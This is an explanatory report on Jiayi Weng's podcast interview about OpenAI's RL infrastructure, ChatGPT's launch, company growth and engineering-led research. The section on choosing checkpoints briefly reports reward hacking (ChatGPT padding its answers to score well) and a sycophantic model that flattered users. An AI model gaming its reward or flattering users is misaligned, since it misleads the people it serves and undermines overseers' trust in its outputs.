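# Jiayi Weng's Chinese-language interviews on how OpenAI works

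## Who Jiayi Weng is and what his interviews record

Jiayi Weng (翁家翌) is a software engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2022 and built much of the software it uses to train language models by reinforcement learning. In January 2026 the WhynotTV Podcast, a Chinese-language technology show, released a roughly two-hour interview with him. About fifty minutes of it concern OpenAI: how its teams work, why he values engineering above research ideas, how employees saw the board's firing of the chief executive, Sam Altman, and why the speed of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, alarmed people inside the company. English readers mostly rely on an unofficial, machine-generated transcript of that part, WhynotTV Podcast's *Jiayi Weng on OpenAI & AI Infrastructure*.

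Weng took part in some of what he describes and knows the rest only from outside, so some of his answers deserve more trust than others. Readers need some idea of his job to judge them.

### What he builds

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program acts, something scores the result, and the training method makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. In the Atari game Pong, for example, the program moves a paddle, gains a point when the ball gets past its opponent and loses one when it misses. After enough games, it learns to play well without anyone telling it how.

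A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which it processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. If asked how to boil an egg, a model with only this training may well produce four more cooking questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the text predictor into a model that answers questions. Weng told the WhynotTV Podcast that OpenAI did not yet use the term "post-training" when he arrived, and his team was called RL.

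Unlike Pong, a conversation has no built-in score, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives one from people's preferences. OpenAI described the procedure when it announced ChatGPT in November 2022. Trainers chatted with the model, and OpenAI picked one of the model's messages at random, sampled several alternatives, and had the trainers rank them. It used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as people would. It then trained the chatbot against those scores with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that keeps each update small. In one example from the announcement, a user asks about Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. An earlier model, InstructGPT, answers as if this happened, while ChatGPT points out that Columbus died in 1506. If a trainer ranks ChatGPT's reply higher, that ranking becomes one more example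 that teaches the reward model to favour such corrections.

Infrastructure is the software that runs all this across many processors. One round of RLHF might take a thousand prompts, spread them over the machines that hold the model, gather the answers, score them, compute an update and copy the changed model back to every machine. If one group of machines keeps answering with an old copy, nothing crashes, but the model learns a little worse, and a researcher looking at the results may blame the idea under test.

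Weng explains why this software is hard to build at OpenAI's scale by pointing to the slowest part of training. In a game, the model is small and takes little compute to run, so the game itself limits the speed of training. With a large language model, the environment is little more than a prompt and is ready within seconds, but generating the answers and updating the model can take hundreds or thousands of seconds if there aren't enough processors. He has worked on both versions of the problem, starting with games.

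### Before OpenAI

Weng studied computer science at Tsinghua University from 2016 to 2020, then finished a master's degree in computational data science at Carnegie Mellon University in May 2022 (dates from his résumé). At Tsinghua he worked in a reinforcement learning group and was on the team that won a single-player track of the 2018 VizDoom competition, in which programs play the shooter game Doom from the screen image. He spent the summer of 2019 at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, working with the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

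His reputation among RL researchers rests on two open-source tools. Tianshou (天授), which he wrote between March and August 2020, is a library of more than twenty RL algorithms in about 4,000 lines of code, short enough for a student to understand and change. EnvPool followed in 2021 at Sea AI Lab in Singapore. It runs many copies of a game in parallel in compiled code, so the learning program spends less time waiting. By his own figures, it is about twenty times as fast as the ordinary Python approach and twice as fast as the best earlier tool. He says on his home page that it can train a Pong player in five minutes on a laptop. Outsiders can download and test both tools, but not the code he wrote for OpenAI.

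He also made tuixue, a website that shows the earliest available appointment at each US visa office. It is on his GitHub account, Trinkle23897, along with the two RL tools. He updated the first version by hand twice a day. He told the podcast that he began to wind down his work on Tianshou in August 2022, a month after joining OpenAI, because it still served what he called "toy benchmarks".

### What OpenAI credits him with

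Weng's home page has ten entries for OpenAI work, from ChatGPT to GPT-5. OpenAI's credits support several of these entries, with some qualifications.

Weng describes himself as the sixth author of ChatGPT, and OpenAI lists him sixth. The first two names are John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the RL team, and Barret Zoph, who had come from Google. The third through twelfth names are in alphabetical order by first name, so Weng's position shows that he belonged to the small group at the head of the list, but not how he ranked within it.

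The 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report* also lists him as an author. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), which covers the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, lists him among eighteen people under "Deployment, alignment, & post-training research". This fits his own description of the job as "multimodal RL".

Weng has a lesser credit on o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. OpenAI lists him under "Contributors", which is separate from "Foundational Contributors" and "Core Contributors". The podcast's host introduces him as a core contributor to every major model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, but by OpenAI's own categories that is too strong for o1.

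The evidence for the remaining entries is Weng's own list. He describes himself as the post-training infrastructure lead for GPT-4o and a core author of the infrastructure behind reinforcement fine-tuning, a service that lets customers apply RL to an OpenAI model. He also lists GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and early work on Operator, an agent that uses a web browser.

In the interview he goes further and says he set up all of OpenAI's RL infrastructure for post-training. He says his name is on so many releases because every team that trained a model used it. The range of releases that credit him makes this plausible, but he probably didn't build all of it, since he also mentions a colleague who wrote special software for running RL on the system that trained GPT-4.

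### One interview, and an essay

Tairan He (何泰然), a robotics researcher, hosts the WhynotTV Podcast. The show was young when Weng appeared on it. Its first three episodes, released between July and September 2025, featured the robotics engineer Shuo Yang, the graphics researcher and founder Yuanming Hu, and Tianqi Chen, who builds machine learning systems. The episodes are long conversations between technical people, and the host assumes a good deal of knowledge.

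Weng's interview is the fourth episode. It was released in January 2026, probably by the middle of the month. *Weng Jiayi Discusses OpenAI on Podcast* dates discussion of the episode on X to about 17 to 19 January, though it is an AI-generated digest and so weak evidence. The two men most likely recorded the interview in the last months of 2025, since the host closes by asking Weng to leave a message "at this time in 2025" and the conversation also covers GPT-5, which came out in August of that year. Weng's "now" therefore refers to the time of recording.

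The chapter list in WhynotTV Podcast's programme notes, *翁家翌*, shows how long the interview spends on each topic. The first hour covers his schooling, Tianshou, tuixue and how he came to join OpenAI, including a story about his job interview with Schulman. The discussion of research versus engineering starts just after the one-hour mark. The firing of Altman gets two and a half minutes, and competition between AI companies gets a five-minute chapter, which is the source of most of the interview's quoted remarks about DeepSeek.

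This is the only known long Chinese-language interview with Weng. Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺) hosts a show of long interviews with Chinese technologists, but it has no known episode with him.

Weng has published one substantial piece since, *Learning Beyond Gradients* (May 2026), which describes an experiment he ran in his spare time with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex wrote game-playing programs out of ordinary rules, with no neural network. It ran each program, studied the logs and video replays, edited the code and tried again. In the Atari game Breakout, one version stuck at 387 points because it kept returning the ball along a path that hit no new bricks. Codex spotted the loop in the replay and added an occasional nudge to the paddle's aim, which raised the score to 507. Further fixes raised it to 864, the maximum. Results across 57 Atari games were uneven, and in Montezuma's Revenge the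 agent got 400 points with little more than a fixed sequence of moves. Weng still proposes the method as a candidate for the next paradigm after large-scale RL, though he admits he can't imagine recognising the objects in photographs with rules alone.

In the interview, Weng kept returning to the idea that you can eventually solve whatever you can try, check and revise quickly. The essay applies this idea to code that others can run. It contains nothing about OpenAI's internal work, and he states that the views are his own and unrelated to any company project. He also thanks Tairan He, the interview's host, for comments, which suggests that the two are on friendly terms.

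It is unclear whether Weng still works at OpenAI. In November 2025, his home page described him as a research engineer there. *Jiayi Weng* (2026), a page of notes on the essay from 10 May, calls him "former OpenAI". Weng names no employer in the essay, and his disclaimer could have been written by a current employee or by someone who had recently left.

### How far to trust the English transcript

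Whoever made the English transcript ran the Chinese audio through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program, and corrected some of the output by hand. The first hour is missing, and the text starts at the question of why Weng never considered a PhD. The rest is readable and often funny, but it has errors in some of the most important passages.

The transcript's worst errors involve 迭代 (*diédài*), the key word of the interview. It means "to iterate", that is, to change something, run the experiment, read the result and repeat. Whisper seems to have transcribed it as several different words, perhaps because *dié* can also mean "to stack" and *tìdài* means "to replace".

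| In the transcript | Probable meaning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| how many times you can "stack" | iterate | Li has "iterations" in the same passage |
| DeepSeek's "deadline is very fast" | its iteration is fast | Li reports fast internal iteration |
| how many times you can "replace" | iterate | the only reading that makes sense |
| the "RL Chef" model | RLHF | sound |
| "Joseph" heads the ChatGPT credits | John Schulman | OpenAI's list |
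| the server "I dropped out of school" | the server for tuixue | *tuixue* means "to drop out of school" |

A global search and replace won't repair this. Weng also talks about real deadlines, in post-training, and about AI really replacing researchers.

Pronoun errors are harder to notice. Chinese speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, and the software has to supply one in English. In the passage on Altman's firing, Weng explains that some board members did not trust Altman. In the English version, the host then asks, "So you don't trust him?" and Weng replies, "I don't trust him." The two men were far more likely still talking about the board than about Weng's own view, since a minute later he argues that the company needs people like Altman in the long run.

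*Insights from the Jiayi Weng Interview* (Li, 2026) is the partial check in the table. Bojie Li adapted it from his own post on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu after listening to part of the episode. Li works in the same field as Weng, and he writes "iteration" where the transcript has nonsense. His article agrees with the transcript on the main points, including Weng's guess that AI will replace researchers first, infrastructure engineers next and salespeople late, but the two sometimes differ on details. In both, Weng recalls that colleagues expected Strawberry, the internal name for o1, to clean up their messy code. Li writes that Weng thought this would take "a year or two", but in the transcript that is roughly how much time has passed without it happening. Li also mixes in his own opinions, so his article can settle what a garbled word meant but not always whether a view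 is Weng's or his own.

That last problem arises in the interview itself, in any language, because the host often sums up and Weng agrees. The host said that the cycle time of infrastructure is life and death for a company like OpenAI. Weng only answered "Yes," but Li reports the claim as Weng's view. The host also gave the figure of going from 30 tries a week to 300, to which Weng replied "Yes. Almost." This report treats such lines as the host's proposals with Weng's assent. In some exchanges, both contributed more evenly. For example, the host suggested an AI agent with unlimited memory for what everyone in a company is doing, and Weng cast it as the CEO.

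## What he saw at OpenAI: small teams, fast releases and growth

Weng joined OpenAI four months before it released ChatGPT. He told the WhynotTV Podcast that the chatbot was not the company's main project when he arrived. One group, John Schulman's RL team, was working on it, and Weng did not expect it to become a hit.

### From web browsing to chat

His first task was a follow-up to WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web before it answered. To browse, the model has to write a query, pick a result, open the page and find the relevant passage, and GPT-3.5 did this badly. The team decided to get the conversation right first, because chat mainly needs a model that follows instructions, and RLHF could teach that.

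Weng says the code for running PPO on GPT-3.5 also caused trouble, because it was hard to use and broke down several times. A newer code base was ready around late August 2022, so he connected PPO to it and ran it on GPT-4 in about September, then on GPT-3.5. These dates fit Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, in which Brockman recalls that GPT-4 finished training "in August or so". OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023.

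OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Weng says the aim was to collect data from real users. The team expected ten or twenty thousand users at first and then a decline, and it might have closed the site after about five days. He was apparently at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, at the time (the transcript has "running Neurons"). Within days the people around him were talking about ChatGPT, and the traffic had overwhelmed the servers several times. When the host asks about the growth curve, Weng's answer in the transcript is "It's an index", probably a mistranslation of "exponential", since *zhǐshù* can mean either.

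His colleagues remember equally low expectations. In OpenAI Podcast's *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), the chief research officer, Mark Chen, says OpenAI was still deciding the night before whether to launch. Chen recalls that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, had asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, thought the first day's traffic was a logging error and the second day's was a local craze among Japanese Reddit users. On the third day he expected it to die off, and on the fourth he changed his mind. Brockman adds that OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to test the chatbot, which didn't suggest much public demand.

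The accounts differ on the plan. According to *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, a summary of an interview with Turley, the team expected to wind the product down after learning from early data, which is close to what Weng says. Brockman saw the launch as practice for GPT-4's release, so that the software for serving users would be ready by then. Weng's version could still be right, since people on different teams could easily have had different plans for something they all expected to be small.

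Weng's statement that "only our team" worked on ChatGPT is harder to accept. According to *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, volunteers from across OpenAI spent a couple of months on prototypes such as meeting bots and coding tools. Users kept trying to do other things with them, so the volunteers concluded they should release something open-ended. Lenny's Podcast's *Inside ChatGPT* puts the time from the decision to ship to the launch at ten days. Weng probably means the model, which his team trained, while the volunteers worked on the product around it.

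The builders may have misjudged the chatbot so badly because they had grown used to it. Weng had used it throughout its development. It solved a small coding problem for him, then he ran into its limits, and no single improvement felt sudden, whereas his friends saw all the improvements at once. Brockman similarly says that once employees had GPT-4, they noticed only the flaws in GPT-3.5. Chen also thinks that people who build models get used to them too quickly to judge how outsiders will react. The explanation is plausible, although these colleagues have retold the story for years, so their accounts are not independent.

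### Choosing a version when the score misleads

Weng says the main difficulty of RLHF in 2022 was that nobody knew how to measure whether one version of a model was better than another. Post-training produces many saved versions, called checkpoints, and somebody had to pick one to release without knowing whether the one with the highest reward score was the best.

The reward model only estimates what people would prefer. Suppose trainers tend to rank longer answers higher because they look more thorough. The reward model learns to favor length, and the chatbot learns to write more. The extra detail helps at first, but eventually the chatbot pads its answers and still scores well. This is called reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. OpenAI had this problem with ChatGPT, and in announcing the chatbot it attributed the wordiness partly to trainers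 who preferred longer answers.

Weng describes the effect as two curves, though the transcript is muddled here. The measured reward rises and then goes flat, while the real quality rises and then slowly falls. Once the reward is flat, it can't be used to tell which versions came before the decline. If versions A, B and C score 70, 84 and 85, C ranks highest, even if people would much rather talk to B.

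The team also built benchmarks, in which each version answered test questions. The results varied so much from run to run that the team could use a benchmark only to check whether a version met a minimum standard. (The transcript has "a tree" for a benchmark, probably because *shù* can mean "tree" or "number".) In the end, staff loaded the candidates, chatted with each, asked more colleagues to try them and voted. The host remarks that they were using human feedback to evaluate RLHF. Weng agrees and says they had no technical alternative at the time.

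Weng is the only source for the vote, but he was there, and the story doesn't make him or the company look good. Voting should work well against padding, which anyone notices after a few minutes of chatting, but it works less well against faults that people enjoy. Chen told the OpenAI Podcast that OpenAI later trained models to give replies that earn a thumbs-up from users, and that the wrong balance can make a model sycophantic. OpenAI released one such model to the public, and the podcast's host recalls it telling people they had an IQ of 190. Chen says a small fraction of heavy users flagged the problem, while most people didn't notice. Employees voting on checkpoints could make the same mistake, because they like praise too.

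Weng mentions no safety review of ChatGPT or any later model. This is only weak evidence that none took place, because the host never asks about one and the WhynotTV Podcast's programme notes list no chapter on safety. Weng also doesn't mention the testing of GPT-4, although OpenAI's technical report on that model describes how more than fifty outside experts tried to make it misbehave before release.

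He was also describing a company he still worked for. When the host asks why he didn't blog in 2022 about the gap between academic and industrial RL, he jokes that OpenAI would have called him a "secret agent", presumably meaning a leaker. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company dismissed the researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. According to the report, they disputed its account and accused it of putting its interests before safety.

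### From 280 people to 3,000

At first, OpenAI seemed to Weng like a big laboratory, where people with good research judgment pointed out a direction and others followed it. The RL team changed when Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Liam Fedus arrived from Google. (Weng gives only their first names; the surnames come from OpenAI's ChatGPT credits.) They brought what Weng calls Google's "advanced productivity", the habit of running many quick experiments instead of waiting for a brilliant idea. Zoph later became vice president of research for post-training, according to the listing for his seminar with Schulman, *ChatGPT and the Art of Post-Training*.

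"I am 280," Weng says of the company's size when he joined. He could mean that he was employee number 280 or that there were about 280 people, which is nearly the same thing. The host puts the staff at over 3,000 by the time of the interview. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build Codex, published an essay about OpenAI in July 2025 after leaving. According to his figures, as given by Willison (2025) in *Reflections on OpenAI*, the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in just over a year, and by the end he was in the top 30% by tenure. These figures are consistent, because he would have been about a third of the way down a list of staff by tenure if everyone had stayed, and a few departures would have moved him up to 30%.

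The host quotes Altman as attributing OpenAI's success to small teams of very talented people who don't tolerate mediocre work. Weng agrees that such a team lets one person make something unexpected. He thinks OpenAI is becoming less likely to stay that way as it grows, but that it can always set aside a small team to do some research.

OpenAI did this in 2025, when one of its models reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the researcher Alex Wei says the core team had three members and the final push took a couple of months. Another member, Noam Brown, says it was mostly Wei's work. Many colleagues doubted Wei's technique but thought he should be free to try it. About two months before the contest, one of them gave the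 model less than a one-in-three chance of gold.

Wei also says the result would have been impossible without the people who handled pretraining, RL training and inference (running the trained model). So the three people could move quickly because a much larger group at the company, including Weng, had already built nearly everything they needed.

In Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), Ashvin Nair, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models before moving to the coding company Cursor, describes how a small project grew after it succeeded. The show notes on Latent Space's site say the reasoning team grew from a dozen people to more than 300. In the conversation, Nair says he lost track of the numbers, and that the larger figure includes people who worked on safety and evaluation once o3 became a product. The host remembers a dozen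 people from the video about o1, and Nair replies that the full list of o1's contributors was probably 50 to 100. If both counts include everyone who contributed, the team grew three- to sixfold in about a year, rather than the twenty-five-fold implied by the show notes.

### How decisions and results travel

The host suggests that OpenAI's leaders might protect its small-team style by simplifying the structure and cancelling pointless meetings. Weng thinks the structure matters more than the meetings, and by structure he means the flow of information. Decisions should travel from top to bottom, and news of progress from bottom to top, without distortion. Otherwise the top and bottom end up working in different directions. He compares such a company to a toy brick figure whose body has moved but whose feet have not.

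In his view, this only works if the leaders know the technical details first-hand. He says Brockman helped build most of the infrastructure, and Altman used to have a research assistant who helped him follow the company's latest work. There is a lot to follow, as the programme notes for Core Memory Podcast's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) describe a lab of 500 people, with 300 internal research projects for Chen to rank.

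Growth makes shared context harder to maintain. Suppose an engineer adds a delay to some training code because without it two machines sometimes overwrite each other's results. She moves to another team, and her successor, who doesn't know the reason for the delay, removes it to save time. Weeks later, the errors return in somebody else's experiment. Weng says such gaps in shared knowledge are why people "write some strange things" in OpenAI's code. He thinks a growing company can't keep everyone working from the same knowledge, even if it keeps hiring talented people, so he expects a small start-up to move faster.

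French-Owen's description of the code supports him. OpenAI keeps most of it in one enormous repository, where libraries by ten-year Google veterans sit beside throwaway notebooks by new PhDs, and nobody enforces a common style. "Everything breaks when you scale that quickly," he wrote, a line Tangermann quoted in *OpenAI Engineer Quits, Says Company Is Pure Chaos Inside*. Nair says the product and RL people were on different sides of the organisation, and that OpenAI's line-up of models partly reflects which teams it has. Even Brockman told Stratechery that the company had "a lot of management debt" a couple of years ago, though he believes it has since done the hard work of maturing.

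French-Owen also describes deliberate barriers to sharing information, which Weng doesn't mention. According to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos*, OpenAI divides information among separate Slack workspaces with layers of permissions. Some gaps in what employees know therefore result from company policy rather than size. Weng may have noticed these gaps less than most employees because every team that trained a model used his software.

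### Hours

Building the RL infrastructure wore Weng out. He debugged from the time he got up until he went to sleep, six days a week on average. He once went to the emergency room with a severe headache, but the doctor found nothing wrong. He calls this pace unsustainable and now runs regularly.

French-Owen's schedule was similar during the seven weeks his team took to build and launch Codex. He worked until 11 or midnight most nights, got up with a newborn at 5:30, was back in the office by 7 and worked most weekends. After ChatGPT's launch, Turley says, staff worked around the clock to keep the site up. They eventually put up an outage page with a short AI-written poem, partly so people could have some holiday.

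These stories are all about important launches, and hours elsewhere in the company may be quite different. Weng says post-training teams have clear deadlines and feel the most pressure, while his current team, which is rebuilding the infrastructure, feels less.

### The board crisis and replacing people

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, and he was back within days. In Weng's account, Sutskever and some other directors didn't trust Altman and voted him out. A popular theory was that Sutskever had seen an alarming research result, which Weng calls a rumour. The staff were astonished, and the board didn't explain how it had reached the decision. Nair was astonished too, and thought it was a joke when a friend told him the news that Friday afternoon.

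Weng and Nair can say what employees knew, but neither was in the boardroom. Brockman, who chaired the board until that day, was closer, and he blames interpersonal tensions that the company should have dealt with earlier. This fits Weng's view that the cause was distrust, not a discovery. But Brockman was Altman's ally, so he isn't a neutral witness.

Weng says many employees sided with Altman because they doubted that a pure technologist could lead the company, which needs someone to raise money, secure computing power and win people over. The staff letter supporting Altman probably made employees look more united than they were. Nair signed it, as did about 95% of employees by his host's estimate, but he also thought the question of who should govern such a company deserved a proper discussion, and he was willing to forget about his equity to have it.

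When the host asks about the many people who have left OpenAI since, Weng says that a healthy organisation can replace anyone, as long as it keeps training new people. (The transcript has him saying that it must "build snow", almost certainly a mishearing of *zàoxuè*, "to make blood".) He includes himself, saying that any normal person with his context could take over his job. Still, he was sad for a whole afternoon when Schulman left.

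The essayist Gwern takes the opposite view. He argues that OpenAI's advantage lay in the taste and agility of its people, that it has little else to protect it from competitors, and that most of those people are gone. But OpenAI has kept producing stronger models. Brockman gave his interview for the launch of Astra, the first model OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. This continued progress favours Weng, although nobody knows what the company would have built if its early researchers had stayed. Weng also says that context gets harder to pass on as a company grows, which is a difficulty for his own position. A replacement needs the predecessor's context, so OpenAI should find people harder to replace at 3,000 employees than at 280.

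## Why he puts engineering before research

Jiayi Weng thinks ideas for improving a model are easy to come by, since people in the field have plenty and an AI model can supply more. Finding out which ones work takes much longer, because even experts often can't tell in advance. Many of Alex Wei's colleagues at OpenAI, for example, doubted the technique behind the gold-medal mathematics model. So a lab can progress only as fast as it can run tests and trust the results, and its infrastructure determines how many such tests it can run in a week. Weng told the WhynotTV Podcast that testing an idea well already amounts to research.

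### Thirty tests or three hundred

The host suggested that better infrastructure might take a team from 30 tries a week to 300, and Jiayi Weng roughly agreed. Neither man calculated how much this would help, so this example uses an invented success rate. Suppose 1% of ideas succeed, each independently of the others. If *p* is the share that succeed and *N* is the number tested, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

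| Tests in a week | Share of tests that show a success | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |
| 300, with bugs that hide half the successes | 0.5% | 78% |
| 150, without bugs | 1% | 78% |
| 30 | 9.6% | 95% |

Bugs that hide half the successes do as much damage here as losing half the tests, so he wants the tests to be correct as well as fast. The last row shows why he cares more about infrastructure than about better ideas. A team that runs only 30 tests would need almost one idea in ten to work to match the faster team. A lab can plan an engineering project that makes testing much faster, but nobody knows how to make a research team's ideas nearly ten times as good.

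The slower team isn't shut out, of course. It reaches the same 95% after ten weeks.

### Where the argument is weaker

Real tests are rarely independent. If the 300 tests are ten small variations on each of 30 ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the chance of a success drops back to 26%. Fast infrastructure makes it easy to test variations instead of new ideas by accident, because a variation is the simplest experiment to set up. Jiayi Weng says that some data experiments only require writing a loop and configuring the data.

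Computing power also limits how much a company can test. Better software can put idle processors to use, but once they are all busy, running more tests means running smaller ones, and an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Greg Brockman told Stratechery in September 2026 that OpenAI is "so compute bottlenecked" that it has to prune what it works on, and a company in that position needs people who can choose well.

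More tests also produce more false alarms. If 1% of 300 ideas are good, the lab has three good ideas and 297 bad ones. If noise makes 2% of the bad ideas look good, about six of them will pass, twice the number of good ideas.

Jiayi Weng accepts that some people choose better than others. He says sitting and thinking is more useful for "Alec", presumably Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT model, than for an ordinary PhD. He also says his own job doesn't take much intelligence, as long as you do things correctly and in the right direction. Better judgment raises the success rate, which helps as much as speed does. For example, 150 tests with a 2% success rate give the same 95% chance of at least one success as 300 tests with a 1% success rate.

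His argument therefore works best for a lab whose people already have good judgment but lack the means to test their ideas. He thinks OpenAI is such a lab, since anyone who works in the field long enough develops some sense of what is worth trying.

### Bugs and the rebuild

A speed-up that helps RL on games can do almost nothing for RL on language models. If running a game takes nine seconds out of every ten, a tool like EnvPool that runs the game twenty times as fast cuts the ten seconds to about one and a half. With a language model, supplying the prompt might take two seconds out of a thousand, so making it instant would save only 0.2%.

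The savings have to come from generation and updates, which are hard to speed up without introducing errors. Suppose the model is generating a thousand answers, and a few very long ones keep the other machines waiting. An engineer can start the update without the long answers. But these may be answers to the hardest questions, so the model would learn less from the problems where it most needs practice.

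Jiayi Weng sees no basic difference when the model is an agent that acts over many steps. But the environment can become slow again, because an agent that repairs software may have to run the program's tests after every change.

Weng was sure that OpenAI's infrastructure still had bugs when he gave the interview. He said that future post-training would be limited by how many bugs the company could fix and how many correct iterations it could run in a given time, and that the rest was unimportant. He said that if you fixed every bug, you might not even need to change the algorithm.

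He may well be right about a method that nobody has yet pushed to its limit. If a bug attaches scores to the wrong answers, every algorithm will look bad, and a researcher could waste months inventing new ones. But some faults lie in the method, and even flawless infrastructure would not have stopped ChatGPT from padding its answers to raise its score from the reward model. He also expects that new kinds of RL may appear, so he probably doesn't mean that research on algorithms is finished.

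His team was rebuilding the infrastructure at the time, partly because of DeepSeek's speed. The old system was more than three years old, which dates it to about 2022, when he connected PPO to a new code base. Since then it had built up technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save time at first but create more work later. The new version was to start from a good overall design and stay small. Researchers would tell the engineers what they needed, and the engineers would handle spreading training across machines. To run an experiment, researchers might only have to change a setting.

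He expects every generation of infrastructure to be knocked down. (The transcript has "pushed back", probably a mistranslation of *tuīdǎo*, "to knock down".) Brockman calls the training of Astra "a real engineering challenge", but it is unclear how much of the rebuilt software the training used.

### Engineers, researchers and PhDs

Jiayi Weng quotes a colleague, who has a PhD in RL and wrote a well-known RL framework, as saying that it is harder to teach a researcher engineering than to teach an engineer research. This follows if research is mostly careful testing, since a good engineer already knows how to do much of that. But it is one person's impression, and Weng's own career is weak evidence for it, because he had worked in research groups at Tsinghua and Mila before joining OpenAI.

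Weng describes his job as selling shovels, like a merchant in a gold rush who earns money whether or not the customers find gold. Research doesn't attract him, and he is happy for others to publish the papers. He wanted his name on as many OpenAI releases as possible and reasoned that a research project would earn him one credit, whereas every team that trained a model would need his infrastructure. He also chose a more visible part of the infrastructure than storing or loading data, where engineers are further from the researchers and get less recognition. He is candid about all this, but his job gives him an interest in believing that infrastructure matters most.

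His advice to students follows the same reasoning. For anyone who wants to work in industry, he calls a PhD a waste of life. He recommends using a master's degree as a springboard, finding out what the AI labs are short of, and doing projects that show you can supply it. He thinks the labs are short of infrastructure, and that the opportunity may have passed by the time a new PhD student graduates. The advice is less useful to someone who wants to be the next "Alec", because research sense takes years of practice and a PhD is one way to get that practice.

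Josh McGrath, a post-training researcher at OpenAI, agrees that the engineering is difficult. According to the show notes for Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, he says that RL has "way more moving parts than pre-training", including tasks, grading systems and outside partners, and that monitoring a training run at 12:30 a.m. means reading unfamiliar code.

But McGrath puts more weight on data and on scores that a lab can trust. RLHF and the newer RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) are mathematically close, but in RLVR a program can check whether a maths answer is right, and nobody can check a preference that way. A more reliable score means fewer false alarms, so McGrath's point fits Jiayi Weng's demand for correct tests. It also shows that infrastructure alone is not enough, since someone still has to find good problems and decide how to grade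 them.

McGrath thinks universities produce too few people who can work on both large computer systems and machine learning research. He says the bottleneck changes every few weeks, so labs need people who can switch between the two. This counts against any fixed ranking of engineering above research.

Lilian Weng (翁荔), who shares Jiayi Weng's surname, built up OpenAI's safety systems team before leaving in 2024. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *裸辞48小时后，北大才女翁荔入职OpenAI* (2026) that she returned in July 2026 to lead a team working on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Earlier that month, she argued that the practical place to start is the harness, the software around a model that handles planning, context and storage. She wrote that today's agents are reliable because of careful harness engineering as well as strong models.

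That is close to Jiayi Weng's view, but by December 2026 Lilian Weng considered good ideas and the ability to direct agents the scarce part. Both could be right for their time. In 2025 a lab might have had more good ideas than it could test, but if agents can now build and run most of the experiments, choosing which experiments to give them matters more.

### Which jobs AI replaces first

The host suggested that AI might replace researchers first. Jiayi Weng agreed, and said infrastructure engineers would come next and salespeople late. He says a model can already produce ideas easily, and many experiments need little knowledge of the company. Infrastructure work needs more context, and a salesperson has to persuade somebody to pay.

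He also didn't yet trust AI to change his own code. He said that training data contains almost no AI infrastructure code, and that testing a change takes too long and costs too much. You can see within seconds whether an agent has moved a button on a web page correctly, but if it changes how a model's parameters are copied between machines, a fault may appear only after hours on thousands of processors.

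His forecast sits awkwardly with his career advice, since it puts the speciality he recommends to students second in line for replacement.

In his May 2026 essay, Jiayi Weng explains in more detail when an agent can maintain code. The code's length matters less than how many parts the agent must consider at once. An agent may easily maintain 500 lines with separate modules, good tests and clear logs, yet struggle with 80 lines that all affect each other. Clearer feedback lets the same agent handle more complicated code. The essay is about game-playing programs. If the same holds for infrastructure, a smaller and cleaner system at OpenAI would also make his own job easier to automate.

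### AI research in late 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* covers figures that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, published in June 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to the company's August risk report, its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its production systems. Jiayi Weng had called the effect of AI on work like his "a very slow process", which now looks wrong. The figures don't cover training infrastructure separately, though, so AI's effect on his own speciality may still lag behind. People still check the code, and The Decoder reports that human review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic.

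Research work has changed too. In February 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Karel D'Oosterlinck, an OpenAI researcher who uses Codex to prepare experiments. Codex searches Slack for relevant discussions, collects useful code from colleagues' unfinished projects and writes notes with links to its sources. It then sets up the experiment and chooses many of the settings. Codex was therefore gathering some of the context that Jiayi Weng had named as an obstacle to automation.

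Choosing what to try next is harder to automate. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web, Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. According to 新智元, OpenAI's timetable called for an AI "research intern" by September 2026 that could take on a few specific problems by itself, and a system in March 2028 that forms hypotheses, designs experiments and draws conclusions.

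So far, AI has taken over much of the coding and experimental set-up that researchers and engineers both do, rather than simply replacing researchers first and engineers second. Brockman told Stratechery that software engineers are becoming more like directors, who supply vision, judgment and feedback.

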